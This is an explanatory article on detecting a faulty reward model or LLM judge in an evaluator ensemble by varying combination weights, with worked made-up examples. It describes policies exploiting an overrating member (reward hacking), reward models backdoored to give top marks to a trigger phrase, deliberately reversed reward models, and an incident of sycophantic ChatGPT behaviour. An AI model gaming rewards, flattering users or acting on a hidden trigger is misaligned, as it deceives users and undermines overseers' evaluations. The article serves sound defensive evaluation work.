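# Detecting a defective member of a reward model or judge ensemble through weight sensitivity

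## What are these ensembles, and how can one member be defective?

An evaluator ensemble is a set of models that score the same item, and a rule that combines their scores into one number. AI developers use that number to compare systems, to choose which of several answers a user sees, and as the target in training. Each model is a *member* of the ensemble, and its *combination weight* sets how much its score counts. One bad member can distort the combined score. *Weight sensitivity* is how much a result changes when one member's weight changes, and it might be a way to find the bad member.

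### Reward models, judges and forecasters

A *reward model* is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Developers usually make one from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, then training the result on pairs of responses in which one is labeled "preferred". *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) gives the standard training loss as −log σ(a − b), where a is the score of the preferred response, b is the score of the other, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss decreases as a − b increases. Because it depends only on this difference, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

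In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the *policy* (the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over possible responses) writes responses, and a reward model scores them in place of human raters. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) studied this method alongside a simpler one, *best-of-n selection*, which samples n responses, scores them all and keeps the top one. Best-of-n changes no parameters but can still search many responses, and the paper's experiments went up to n = 12,500. Either method can lead to *overoptimisation*, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

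An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model that receives a scoring guide along with the response and writes its verdict as text. A small program, the parser, then extracts the score from that text. Several judges scoring the same item form a panel, or jury. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, assembled a pool of ten judges, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet down to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and compared simple averages of their scores with weighted ones. In their own method, a separate predictor estimates how reliable each judge will be on the given text. The judges with the highest predicted reliability form the jury, and each is weighted by its share of the jury's total predicted reliability. Panels also supply rewards for training. The baseline in *Judging the Judges* (2026) is the mean of the judges' scores.

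*Pooled forecasts* have the same structure. Several people or models each give a probability that an event will happen, and the pooled forecast is a weighted average of these probabilities.

One formula covers all of these. For k members, with rᵢ(x) the score that member i gives to item x and wᵢ its weight,

R(x) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x), with Σ wᵢ = 1.

In a plain mean, every weight is 1/k. Because the weights sum to one, raising one member's weight lowers the total weight of the rest. Something like this may have happened in a ChatGPT update that, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. The post gives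 no weights, so how much the new signal contributed is unknown.

### Why a mean helps, and where it fails

Combining members is useful because their errors partly cancel. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the variance of the mean error as v(1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k) for k members whose errors have equal variance v and average pairwise correlation ρ. With five members, this is v/5 if their errors are uncorrelated, but 3v/5 if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, no number of extra members would bring it below v/2. Averaging does not reduce an error that all members share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) extends the point to training, where the result converges, as the ensemble grows, on the policy that the ensemble's average reward favours, including the effects of any bias in that reward.

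Experiments have found that ensembles help. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Under best-of-n selection, the ensembles, including one that simply averaged the models' scores, beat the average single model by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. In *BaseReward* (2025), more complex ways of combining reward models showed no clear advantage over simple averaging. Adding a different model, trained only on text, raised the ensemble's text score from 80.7 to 82.7.

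A mean does not protect, however, against one member that scores far too high. In an equal-weight ensemble of five, a member that overrates a response by 10 points raises the combined score by 2, so the response beats any rival that led by less than that. Coste and colleagues point out that a policy can exploit the member that overestimates even if the others are accurate. With noisy labels, best-of-n selection against the mean overoptimised, though the experiment did not trace this to a single member.

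*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), which proposes replacing the mean with a geometric median, proves a general version of this result. Suppose judge i fails with probability αᵢ, and its failed scores miss the truth by dᵢ on average. The expected error in the mean of k judges is then Σ αᵢdᵢ / k. Adding sound judges shrinks this error, but a large enough miss by one judge can outweigh any number of them. The proof requires scores with no upper limit, such as those from reward models. A judge confined to a scale of 1 to 10 can move a five-member mean by at most 1.8 points, which can still change the outcome of a close comparison.

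Searching for high-scoring responses can make rare overratings common. If the policy produces a certain kind of response once in a thousand samples, a batch of 1,000 contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Best-of-n then returns that response if the ensemble overrates it enough. Rewriting prompts can also make overratings more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a prompt change that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% because the outputs had picked up vocabulary that the judge favored. The system's task was to identify defects, and it had become no more precise at doing so.

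### Types of defect

A *defective member* is one whose scores fail to track the intended quality. The causes range from a coding mistake to sabotage, but for an outside observer, the form of the scoring error matters first. In the table, q is the true quality of a response.

| Defect | What the member reports | Effect on which response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | q plus a fresh error each time | Close contests flip |
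| Constant offset | q + c | None, if every member scores every response |
| Wrong scale | q times some factor | The member counts for too much or too little |
| Collapse to one value | The same number for everything | None directly; its weight does no work |
| Reversed preference | −q | It cancels a sound member of equal weight |
| Errors on unusual responses | q, except on a rare kind of response | Little, until a search finds that kind |
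| Triggered hostile behaviour | q, unless a trigger is present | None, until someone uses the trigger |

A judge can be defective because its verdicts vary at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one, and on one question 56% did (ties counted as a third outcome). The study deliberately used pairs close in quality and varied their order between trials, so a preference for whichever response came first may explain part of the flipping. Repeating the comparison helps, since a majority vote over 11 trials matched the 50-trial verdict 95% of the time.

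A judge with a **constant offset** scores every response too high or too low by the same amount. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian practice exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, yet all twelve had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. In a weighted mean, an offset shifts every candidate equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. It does harm when a fixed pass mark applies, or when a harsh judge skips one response, which raises that response's average relative to the others.

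A member can be defective because its scores are on the wrong scale. Puri and Prakash retrained a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, labelling the politer answer in each pair as preferred. The retrained model still ranked sound advice above harmful advice in about 90% of test pairs, but its average margin fell from 37 points to 3. If its scores were averaged with the original model's, it would have about a twelfth as much influence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns of the opposite problem, that a reward term with large variance can dominate a weighted sum even when its weight is small. A member's nominal weight is therefore a poor guide to its influence. Putting every term on the same scale does not always help. In that paper, it made a search agent worse because correctness no longer counted for more than the lesser goals.

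A judge's scores can collapse toward a single value. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), language models graded attempts at research-level mathematics from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores across the range, but Qwen3-235B-A22B put most of its scores near 10, so they did little to distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

One defect is a **reversed preference**, where a member rewards what it should penalize. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports the classic case, a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The bug also flipped the penalty that keeps a policy close to natural language, so training produced fluent text that was as negative as possible. Puri and Prakash deliberately reversed a reward model by training it on 1,000 medical pairs in which the harmful answer was labelled as preferred. The model went from never preferring harmful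 advice to preferring it in 87.6% of 799 test pairs, most of them outside medicine. Its overall score on the standard benchmark RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, still above an untouched rival's 77.9, so a buyer who checked only that benchmark would have had little reason to worry. The damage to an ensemble depends on its other members. If one of five otherwise equal members is reversed, it cancels one of the others and leaves three fifths of the signal, still in the right direction.

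**Errors on unusual responses.** *OmniStepBench* (2026) tests AI agents on multi-step tasks. A second model audited passing scores that preset rules had flagged as suspicious, and found 143 that the record of the run did not support. Some went to agents stuck in loops, and others to agents that had only written text resembling a call to a software tool. Because the audit covered only flagged passing scores, the figure of 143 counts one type of error and can't be used as an overall error rate.

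**Triggered hostile behaviour.** Someone could publish a reward model that scores normally until a response contains a particular odd phrase, then gives that response top marks. Ordinary test items lack the phrase, so they don't reveal the defect. Anyone who can insert the phrase into a candidate response can strongly influence what the ensemble selects. Puri and Prakash note that practitioners routinely download reward models from public hubs, which makes these models a plausible target for tampering.

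### How often judges malfunction

Unlike most of these defects, unreadable output is something a program can simply count. Acharya and colleagues ran 13 open-weight judges, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on datasets of chatbot responses with reference ratings. Whenever the parser could not read a judge's output, it recorded zeros. This happened in 0.6% of cases on average for the HelpSteer 2 dataset, in 3.4% for the multilingual HelpSteer 3, and never for UltraFeedback. The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of the HelpSteer 3 prompts. It accounts for most of the 3.4% average, since the other twelve judges average about 0.9%. The HelpSteer 3 rates come from a subset of only 100 samples, so small differences between them mean little.

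The failure rate seems to depend on the whole combination of judge, prompt, language and parser, not on size alone. Adding three Claude models to the HelpSteer 3 panel raised its mean failure rate to 6.0%, which implies a rate of roughly 17% for those three. But *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) recorded no parser failures from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 320 items, and Sunkavalli's twelve judges, six of them Claude models, produced readable scores in all of their more than 110,000 calls. Every judge in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) stayed below 3%. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), one large Qwen model was almost perfectly reliable in most settings but failed often when it had to reason step by step in Greek.

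Judges can also refuse to give a score. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a Claude judge declined to score two of six safety questions whatever the response said, and the average was reported over the other four without comment. One judge in *JudgeSense* (2026) declined a quarter of the relevance items, while another given identical prompts declined none. If the pipeline records a zero, it turns a formatting error into a harsh verdict, but if it drops the judge, the problem with offsets returns. A member whose output always parses can still have a more serious defect, as did the reversed reward model of Puri and Prakash, which returned a readable number every time.

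### Can the weights point to the culprit?

Someone who sees only R(x) cannot tell which member produced an error, but can usually change the weights. Turning one member down slightly, or removing it and rescaling the others, and then checking what the ensemble scores or selects takes little compute. Retraining a policy under the new weights takes far more. A large effect is weak evidence by itself that the member is defective, since removing the only accurate member would also change the result. There is also no settled method. "Weight sensitivity" refers to a family of related tests, including leave-one-out comparisons, influence functions, weights fitted to labelled data, and a covariance law for training on combined rewards.

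## What does changing one member's weight measure?

As long as the responses stay the same, changing one member's weight measures only how far that member's scores are from the ensemble's. This follows from algebra that holds for any weighted average, not from a published finding about judges or reward models. Accuracy on labelled items and choices between responses, however, can stay the same under a slight change of weight and then jump as the weight changes further.

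### The effect on one score

Suppose a developer wants member j to count for more. The weights must still sum to one, so the developer takes the same fraction e of every weight and gives the total to member j:

w(e) = (1 − e)·w + e·(all weight on member j).

At e = 0 nothing has changed, and at e = 1 only member j counts. The item x stays fixed, and so does every member's score for it. (A policy in training would react to the new weights by writing different responses, which is a separate effect.) The combined score becomes

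(1 − e)·R(x) + e·rⱼ(x) = R(x) + e·(rⱼ(x) − R(x)).

The combined score therefore changes at the rate rⱼ(x) − R(x), the member's *deviation*. If a member scores a response 2 points above the ensemble, moving 1% of the weight to that member raises the combined score by 0.02. This calculation is exact for any e because the combined score is linear in e.

A negative e takes weight away. Member j's weight is (1 − e)wⱼ + e, which reaches zero at e = −wⱼ/(1 − wⱼ). At that point each of the other weights equals its old value divided by 1 − wⱼ, which is the rescaling that a leave-one-out test performs. So removal is one more point on the same line:

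score without member j = R(x) − [wⱼ/(1 − wⱼ)]·(rⱼ(x) − R(x)).

With five equal weights, the factor in square brackets is 1/4, so removing a member that scores 2 points above the ensemble lowers the result by 0.5. Because the factor is the same for every member, the leave-one-out test ranks members in the same order as their deviations. Unequal weights can change that order. Removing a member with weight 0.4 and a deviation of 0.5 moves the score by 0.33, while removing one with weight 0.05 and a deviation of 2 moves it by 0.11.

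Rescaling the other weights matters because if the developer raised wⱼ and left the rest alone, the combined score would instead change at the rate rⱼ(x). On a panel where every judge gave scores between 100 and 110, each judge would then look very influential even if they all agreed.

Deviations also have a simple relation to disagreement. Weighted by wⱼ, they sum to zero. Their weighted squares sum to

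Σ wⱼ(rⱼ(x) − R(x))²,

which is the variance of the members' scores around the ensemble's score. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, call this quantity the *ambiguity* and point out that it requires no labels. They also prove that the ensemble's squared error equals the weighted average of the members' squared errors minus the ambiguity.

On fixed items, someone who already has the members' scores therefore learns nothing new by changing the weights. Unlike the variance, which summarises the deviations in one number, weight sensitivity shows which member deviates and in which direction.

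### A five-member example

The following scores are made up. Five members with equal weights of 0.20 score two responses, A and B, on a common scale.

| Member | Score for A | Score for B | Deviation on A | A's lead if this member is removed | Flip weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.600 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.575 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.600 | 0.75 |
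| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.575 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.2 | +2.0 | −0.150 | 0.051 |

The mean is 1.00 for A and 0.56 for B, so the ensemble picks A, although four of its five members prefer B. The variance on A is 1.004, and member 5 accounts for 80% of it. If members 2 and 5 swapped scores, so that the 3.0 came from member 2, the variance would be the same and only the list of deviations would differ.

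The *flip weight* is the weight at which the choice changes. To find it for member 5, compare the two sides of the argument. Member 5 prefers A by 3.0 − 0.2 = 2.8. The other four, averaged, prefer B by 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. If member 5 has weight v and the others share the rest equally, A's lead is

2.8v − 0.15(1 − v),

which is zero at v = 0.15/2.95, or about 0.051. Below that weight, B wins. Removing any one of the other members makes A's lead larger, since each of them was pulling towards B. To flip the choice by changing member 1's weight, the developer would have to raise it from 0.20 to 0.75.

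A test that shifts the weights only slightly could miss this. Halving member 5's weight to 0.10 cuts A's lead from 0.44 to 0.145, but A still wins, so someone who recorded only the winner would see no effect. The size of the lead is also worth recording because it changes whenever a weight does.

Member 5's deviation, leave-one-out effect and flip weight don't show that it is wrong, because they are the same whatever A's true quality is. If A's true quality is 0.5, the members' average squared error on A is 1.254. Subtracting the variance of their scores, 1.004, gives the ensemble's squared error of 0.25, and removing member 5 corrects the ensemble's score exactly. If A's true quality is 3.0, the average squared error is 5.004, the ensemble's squared error is 4.00, and removing member 5 discards the only accurate score.

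Flip weights are an old idea in decision analysis, where people rank options such as building sites by a weighted sum of criteria such as cost and safety. *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Some Deterministic Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods* (Triantaphyllou and Sánchez, 1997) presented a method for testing how such rankings depend on the weights. *Weight stability intervals for multi-criteria decision analysis using the weighted sum model* (2026) uses the term "weight stability interval" for the range of one weight over which the ranking stays the same. If we treat ensemble members as the criteria, member 5's interval runs from 0.051 to 1.

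The calculation extends to best-of-n selection. Each candidate's combined score, plotted against member 5's weight, is a straight line, and the candidate with the highest line at a given weight wins. Two straight lines cross at most once, so a candidate that falls behind a rival as the weight drops stays behind as the weight drops further. A developer who has stored the members' scores can find every crossing without calling a model.

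### Majority votes

If each member instead votes for the response it scores higher, B wins the example by four votes to one. Member 5's score of 3.0 counts no more than a score of 0.21 would, and removing any one member leaves B ahead. A would win only if member 5 had more than half of the total weight.

Under equal weights, one member's vote in a panel of five matters only when the other four split two against two. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. The other four then split evenly on 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 15% of items. On the remaining 85%, a leave-one-out test finds no effect, even if the member's vote was wrong. The test also needs a rule for ties, because removing one member of a three-to-two majority leaves two against two.

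This insensitivity makes voting a poor source of evidence about individual members unless the test covers many items. It also protects the ensemble from member 5. Medians and other robust rules have the same trade-off.

### Why the scores need a common scale

A constant offset can make a harmless member look suspicious. Suppose member 5 adds 10 to every score, so that it scores A at 13.0 and B at 10.2. Its deviation rises from 2.0 to 10.0 on A and from −0.36 to 7.64 on B, but the gap between the two deviations is still 2.36 and the flip weight is unchanged. A developer should therefore measure sensitivity on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, or subtract each member's average score first.

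The units matter even for differences. If member 5 reported its scores in units ten times larger, it would give A 0.30 and B 0.02. Its preference between the two responses would be the same, but B would win at equal weights, and the flip weight would be 0.35 instead of 0.051. A test on unscaled scores can't separate how much a member disagrees from how large its numbers are. The politeness-trained reward model of Puri and Prakash would appear to have almost no effect in such a test.

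The usual remedy is to standardise each member's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both computed over a reference set of responses. The reference set has to be large. If it held only A and B, every member's scores would become +1 and −1, and the average would turn into a majority vote.

Standardising can also create outliers. If a judge gives 99 responses a 10 and one response a 9, its standard deviation is about 0.1. The single 9 then becomes a score about ten standard deviations below the judge's average, and the judge appears to disagree extremely with the other members on that response. It is safer to check for members with almost no spread before standardising and handle them separately.

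### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians have long asked how much one data point affects an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator. In the modern definition, a new point gets a small share e of the total weight, and the weights of the existing data are scaled by 1 − e. The *influence function* is the resulting change in the estimate divided by e, as e goes to zero. For the mean, it equals the new point's value minus the mean of the existing data.

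This is the same calculation as the one for members. On one item, the members' scores are the data, and the combination weights give the fraction of the data at each score. The influence of member j's score on the mean is rⱼ(x) − R(x). This influence grows with the score without limit, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) treats an unbounded influence function as a sign of sensitivity to extreme observations.

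The leave-one-out formula also has a counterpart in regression, *Cook's distance*, which measures how much the fitted results change when an analyst deletes one data point. *Influence Sketching* (2016) describes it as discrepancy (how badly the point fits) times leverage (how much its position lets it affect the fit). For an ensemble member, the deviation is the discrepancy and wⱼ/(1 − wⱼ) is the leverage.

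However, the effect of deleting a point does not always show how sensitive the results are to small changes in its weight. *Assessment of Local Influence* (Cook, 1986) compared two points in a regression that had equal effects when deleted. One fitted the line closely but had very high leverage, and the other fitted badly but had very little leverage. Near full weight, the curve relating weight to the change in the results bent nearly 400 times more sharply for the second point. Making the first point's error variance ten times larger would not have had serious consequences, but deleting the point would have.

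This cannot happen with a single combined score, because the line is straight. Cook's simplest case, a sample with no explanatory variables, is closer to an ensemble. In that case, the change of weights with the greatest local effect is proportional to the residuals, which are each value's difference from the mean. By the same reasoning, the most efficient way to lower A's score in the five-member example is to take weight from member 5 and spread it over the others in proportion to their deviations, with slightly more for member 3. Cook also found that the maximum curvature in this case is always 2, whatever the data, so it cannot be used to detect errors. The residuals can still reveal a gross error.

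### When the result depends on labels

Changing a member's weight slightly and removing the member can have different effects when the result is an accuracy. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, combined three detectors of AI-written text: a fine-tuned language model, a test of how rewording a text changes its likelihood, and a classifier based on writing style. The best weights were close to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The ensemble was 94.2% accurate on a test set that included text from newer generators.

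Shifting each weight by up to 0.15 and rescaling kept accuracy above 93.5%. Removing a detector cost more:

| Ensemble | Accuracy | Human scientific text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three detectors | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Without the language model | 89.7% | 7.9% |
| Without the likelihood test | 91.1% | 6.4% |
| Without the style classifier | 92.0% | 8.6% |

The results of the two tests are not quite consistent. The style classifier had a weight of about 0.15, so lowering it by 0.15 should have the same effect as removing the classifier, yet removing it lowered accuracy to 92.0%. Perhaps its exact weight was higher, or the shifts did not reduce it to zero. The general pattern is still plausible, because a small weight change alters only the verdicts that were already close to the threshold.

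The effect of removing a detector also depended on which result was measured. Removing the style classifier changed overall accuracy the least but increased false accusations against scientists the most. Removing the language model reduced accuracy the most, and it was the best of the three detectors on its own, so in this case a large effect was a sign of a valuable member.

### Two votes out of 57,477

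The best-known use of reweighting in AI evaluation is on the votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard comes from a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each language model i a strength θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j to σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, as before. The probabilities depend only on differences in strength, so the site fixes the scale by assigning one reference model a score of 1,114.

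Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* Rankings, asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the order. Trying every subset is hopeless. Even for 400 data points, there are more than a billion ways to remove four, and at one second each the refits would take 33 years. That example comes from Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, whose shortcut Huang and colleagues adapted. It has four steps:

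1. Give every vote a weight of 1 and fit the model.
2. Calculate how fast the gap between two language models, θᵢ − θⱼ, changes with each vote's weight. This is the vote's influence.
3. Sort the votes by influence, and add up the largest ones that favour the leader to predict what removing them would do.
4. Remove those votes, fit the model again and check whether the order has really changed.

Steps 2 and 3 are a first-order approximation, since they treat the gap as linear in the weights. Step 4 is exact, so the method produces no false alarms. The whole procedure took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

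Removing two of Chatbot Arena's 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed which model ranked first, but removing 1% at random, about 575 votes, left the leader unchanged in 77 of 100 trials. First place was much less sensitive on MT-bench, a smaller comparison with carefully designed questions and expert voters, where changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Using language models as the voters made no consistent difference to this sensitivity. The leader changed after the removal of 9 of 49,938 votes on a version of Chatbot Arena judged by language models, and 40 of 2,400 on a version of MT-bench judged the same way.

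The two votes that decided first place look odd. In both, a leading GPT-4 model lost to a model ranked far below it, although GPT-5.1 judged GPT-4's answers clearly more useful. But the single vote that decided tenth place looks ordinary, since the tenth-ranked model beat the eleventh. A vote can be decisive because the contest is close. When Huang and colleagues removed every match involving the second-placed model, leaving the leader with a weaker rival, it took 38 votes to change first place instead of two.

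Broderick and colleagues had found the same in economics. In a study of small loans to about 16,500 Mexican households, removing one household changed the estimated effect on business profit from −4.55 dollars per fortnight to +0.40. The original estimate had a standard error of 5.88, so it was not clearly different from zero. They show that when an effect is small relative to the noise, such sensitivity can arise even if the statistical model is correct and the data contain no gross outliers. Similarly, in an ensemble, a flip weight very close to a member's current weight may only mean that the two responses were nearly tied.

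The Arena study changed the weights of individual votes. Its method could in principle cover judges by giving all of one judge's votes a common weight. The judge's first-order influence would then be the sum of its votes' influences. This first-order approximation is reliable only when a small share of the data is removed. In a simulated regression, Broderick and colleagues found it very good below about 2.5% of the data, whereas dropping one of five equally active judges removes 20%.

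The approximation is also unnecessary with so few judges. Huang and colleagues warn that their method can miss fragile rankings because of *masking*, where several data points have a large effect together but none stands out alone. Two members that overrate the same response can mask each other in the same way, since removing either one leaves the other's error in place. Votes have too many combinations to check, but there are only 30 ways to remove at least one member from a panel of five and keep at least one, so a developer who has already stored the scores can try them all.

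## Can optimising against the ensemble expose a bad reward model?

Training a policy against the ensemble can expose a bad reward model, because training produces responses that the original test items did not contain. But training alone shows only that two members disagree, and identifying the bad one requires other members or trusted labels.

The calculations so far all use existing responses. If a member overrates only a strange kind of response that appears once in 10,000 samples, a test set of 500 ordinary responses has a 95% chance of containing none, in which case the member will look sound at every weight. Training against the ensemble can make such responses common enough to study.

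### How a new weight changes the policy

The usual training objective is the average combined score minus a penalty for moving away from the *base policy*, which is the model before this stage of training:

average of R(y) − b·KL(policy ‖ base).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the base policy's. The number b sets the price of moving, so a small b means harder optimisation. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof that the best policy under this objective is

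π(y) = base(y)·exp(R(y)/b) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If one response outscores another by b, training multiplies its odds against the other by e, or about 2.7.

Let f be anything measurable about a response, such as its length or its true quality. We can derive how member j's weight affects the average of f in three steps.

1. Take logarithms: log π(y) = log base(y) + Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)/b − log Z.
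2. Raise wⱼ slightly and leave the other weights alone. The sum changes at the rate rⱼ(y)/b, and log Z changes at the rate E[rⱼ]/b, where E is the average under the optimised policy. So log π(y) changes at the rate (rⱼ(y) − E[rⱼ])/b.
3. The average of f is Σ π(y)f(y), so it changes at the rate Σ π(y)f(y)(rⱼ(y) − E[rⱼ])/b.

That last sum is a covariance divided by b:

dE[f]/dwⱼ = Cov(f, rⱼ)/b.

The covariance is positive if the responses that member j scores above its own average also tend to have a high f. Choosing another member's score as f gives

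dE[rᵢ]/dwⱼ = Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)/b.

For five members this is a five-by-five matrix. The entry in row i and column j predicts how member i's average score would change if the developer retrained with slightly more weight on member j. The developer can estimate every entry from one batch of the optimised policy's responses, without retraining. The diagonal entries are variances, which are never negative, so raising a member's weight never lowers that member's average score.

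Raising wⱼ alone also makes the whole reward larger, which has the same effect as lowering b. To keep the weights summing to one, the developer can take the same fraction from every weight and add the total to wⱼ, as before. The combined score then changes at the rate rⱼ − R, the member's deviation, and the average of f changes at the rate Cov(f, rⱼ − R)/b.

Published results come close to this formula. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the total change in the average of f between the base and optimised policies is Cov(f, exp(R/b))/Z, with the covariance taken under the base policy. Gaikwad (2025) takes the same kind of derivative with respect to optimisation strength in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*. If the learned score has positive variance and a negative covariance with true value, more optimisation raises the score and lowers true value.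 The version for one member's weight follows by the same algebra.

### A three-response example

In this made-up example, a policy can give an ordinary response, a good one or an exploit, which is a bad response that the defective member rates very highly. The sound member has a weight of 0.8 and the defective member 0.2, and b is 0.25.

| Response | Base probability | Sound member | Defective member | Combined score | Optimised probability |
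|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Good | 0.39 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.763 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | −1 | 12 | 1.6 | 0.216 |

The last column is each base probability multiplied by exp(R/b), then divided by the sum of the products. The factors are 1, e⁴ = 54.6 and e^6.4 = 601.8, so the products are 0.60, 21.29 and 6.02, which sum to 27.91. The exploit rises from 1% of responses to about 22%.

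Under the base policy, the sound member's average score is 0.38, the defective member's is 0.51, and the average product of their scores is 0.39 − 0.12 = 0.27. Their covariance is 0.27 − 0.38 × 0.51, or about +0.08. Under the optimised policy, the averages are 0.547 and 3.350 and the average product is −1.825, so the covariance is −1.825 − 0.547 × 3.350, or about −3.66.

A developer who tested the members on 100 base responses would have a 37% chance of drawing no exploits. The two members would then give identical scores to every response, and the developer could not tell them apart with any choice of weights. A sample of 100 responses from the optimised policy would contain about 22 exploits.

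The weight of the defective member has a much sharper effect here than it does on a fixed score:

| Weight of defective member | Share of exploits | Average sound score | Covariance of the two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0008% | 0.97 | +0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.15% | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 0.15 | 2.0% | 0.93 | −0.40 |
| 0.20 | 21.6% | 0.55 | −3.66 |
| 0.25 | 78.7% | −0.58 | −3.64 |
| 0.30 | 98.0% | −0.96 | −0.42 |

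The covariance shrinks again in the last row because nearly every response is now an exploit, which leaves little variation to measure. Someone who checked only the final policy could see a modest covariance and miss how widespread the exploits are. It is safer to save samples throughout training and calculate the matrix at each stage.

The derivative is also reliable only for small changes. At a weight of 0.20, it predicts that moving 1% of the total weight to the defective member would lower the sound member's average score by 0.139, and the true fall is 0.155. Extending the same slope to full removal of the defective member predicts a rise of 3.47, but the true rise is 0.43, and the sound member never gives a score above 1. The extrapolation fails because the average over an optimised policy is not linear in the weight, even though a single combined score is.

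The penalty b controls how visible the exploit is. As b falls from very large values towards 0.4, the average sound score rises from 0.38 to about 0.71. It then drops to 0.55 at b = 0.25 and 0.32 at b = 0.20, while the average combined score keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, and it suggests that a training run with a deliberately small b, not intended for deployment, can bring out exploits that the production setting would keep rare. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, two conservative ways of combining reward models still needed a small KL penalty to remove overoptimisation completely when the policy was trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

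### Which member is at fault?

In the example, adding a little weight to either the defective or the sound member lowers the other's average score at the same rate, 3.66/0.25 = 14.6, because covariance is symmetric. These rates therefore don't show which member is defective. As in the five-member example, the numbers would be the same if the outlier were right and the "exploit" were really an excellent answer.

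The variance is 0.68 for the sound member and 20.6 for the defective one, but a large variance shows only that a member's scores are widely spread. Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all members share, because adding any amount to a response's assumed quality and subtracting it from every member's assumed error leaves all the scores unchanged.

Adding members helps somewhat. Suppose four sound members with identical scores and weights of 0.2 each replace the single sound member. Each of the four has a covariance of +0.68 with the other three and −3.66 with the fifth, so the fifth stands out. But the same pattern would appear if the four shared a blind spot and the fifth were accurate. If every member overrates the exploit, there may be no conflict at all. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), training led to outputs very unlike the reward models' training data,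 and the individual reward models and the ensemble all scored those outputs too highly.

Trusted labels break the symmetry because, if f is a reliable measure of quality, the sign of Cov(f, rⱼ) shows whether more weight on member j would help or harm. For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the member's average scores on responses with and without the trait, where p is the share of responses that have it.

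OpenAI made a comparison of this kind on a production model. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Researchers compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. A reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The researchers could identify this signal because they looked at each reward signal separately. They also relied on a judgement from outside the ensemble, since people had already decided that the goblins were unwelcome. OpenAI both removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, so its account does not isolate the effect of removing the signal.

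The choice of f matters as much as the statistics. Before the sycophantic ChatGPT update, OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the combined model generally did well in offline evaluations and small user trials.

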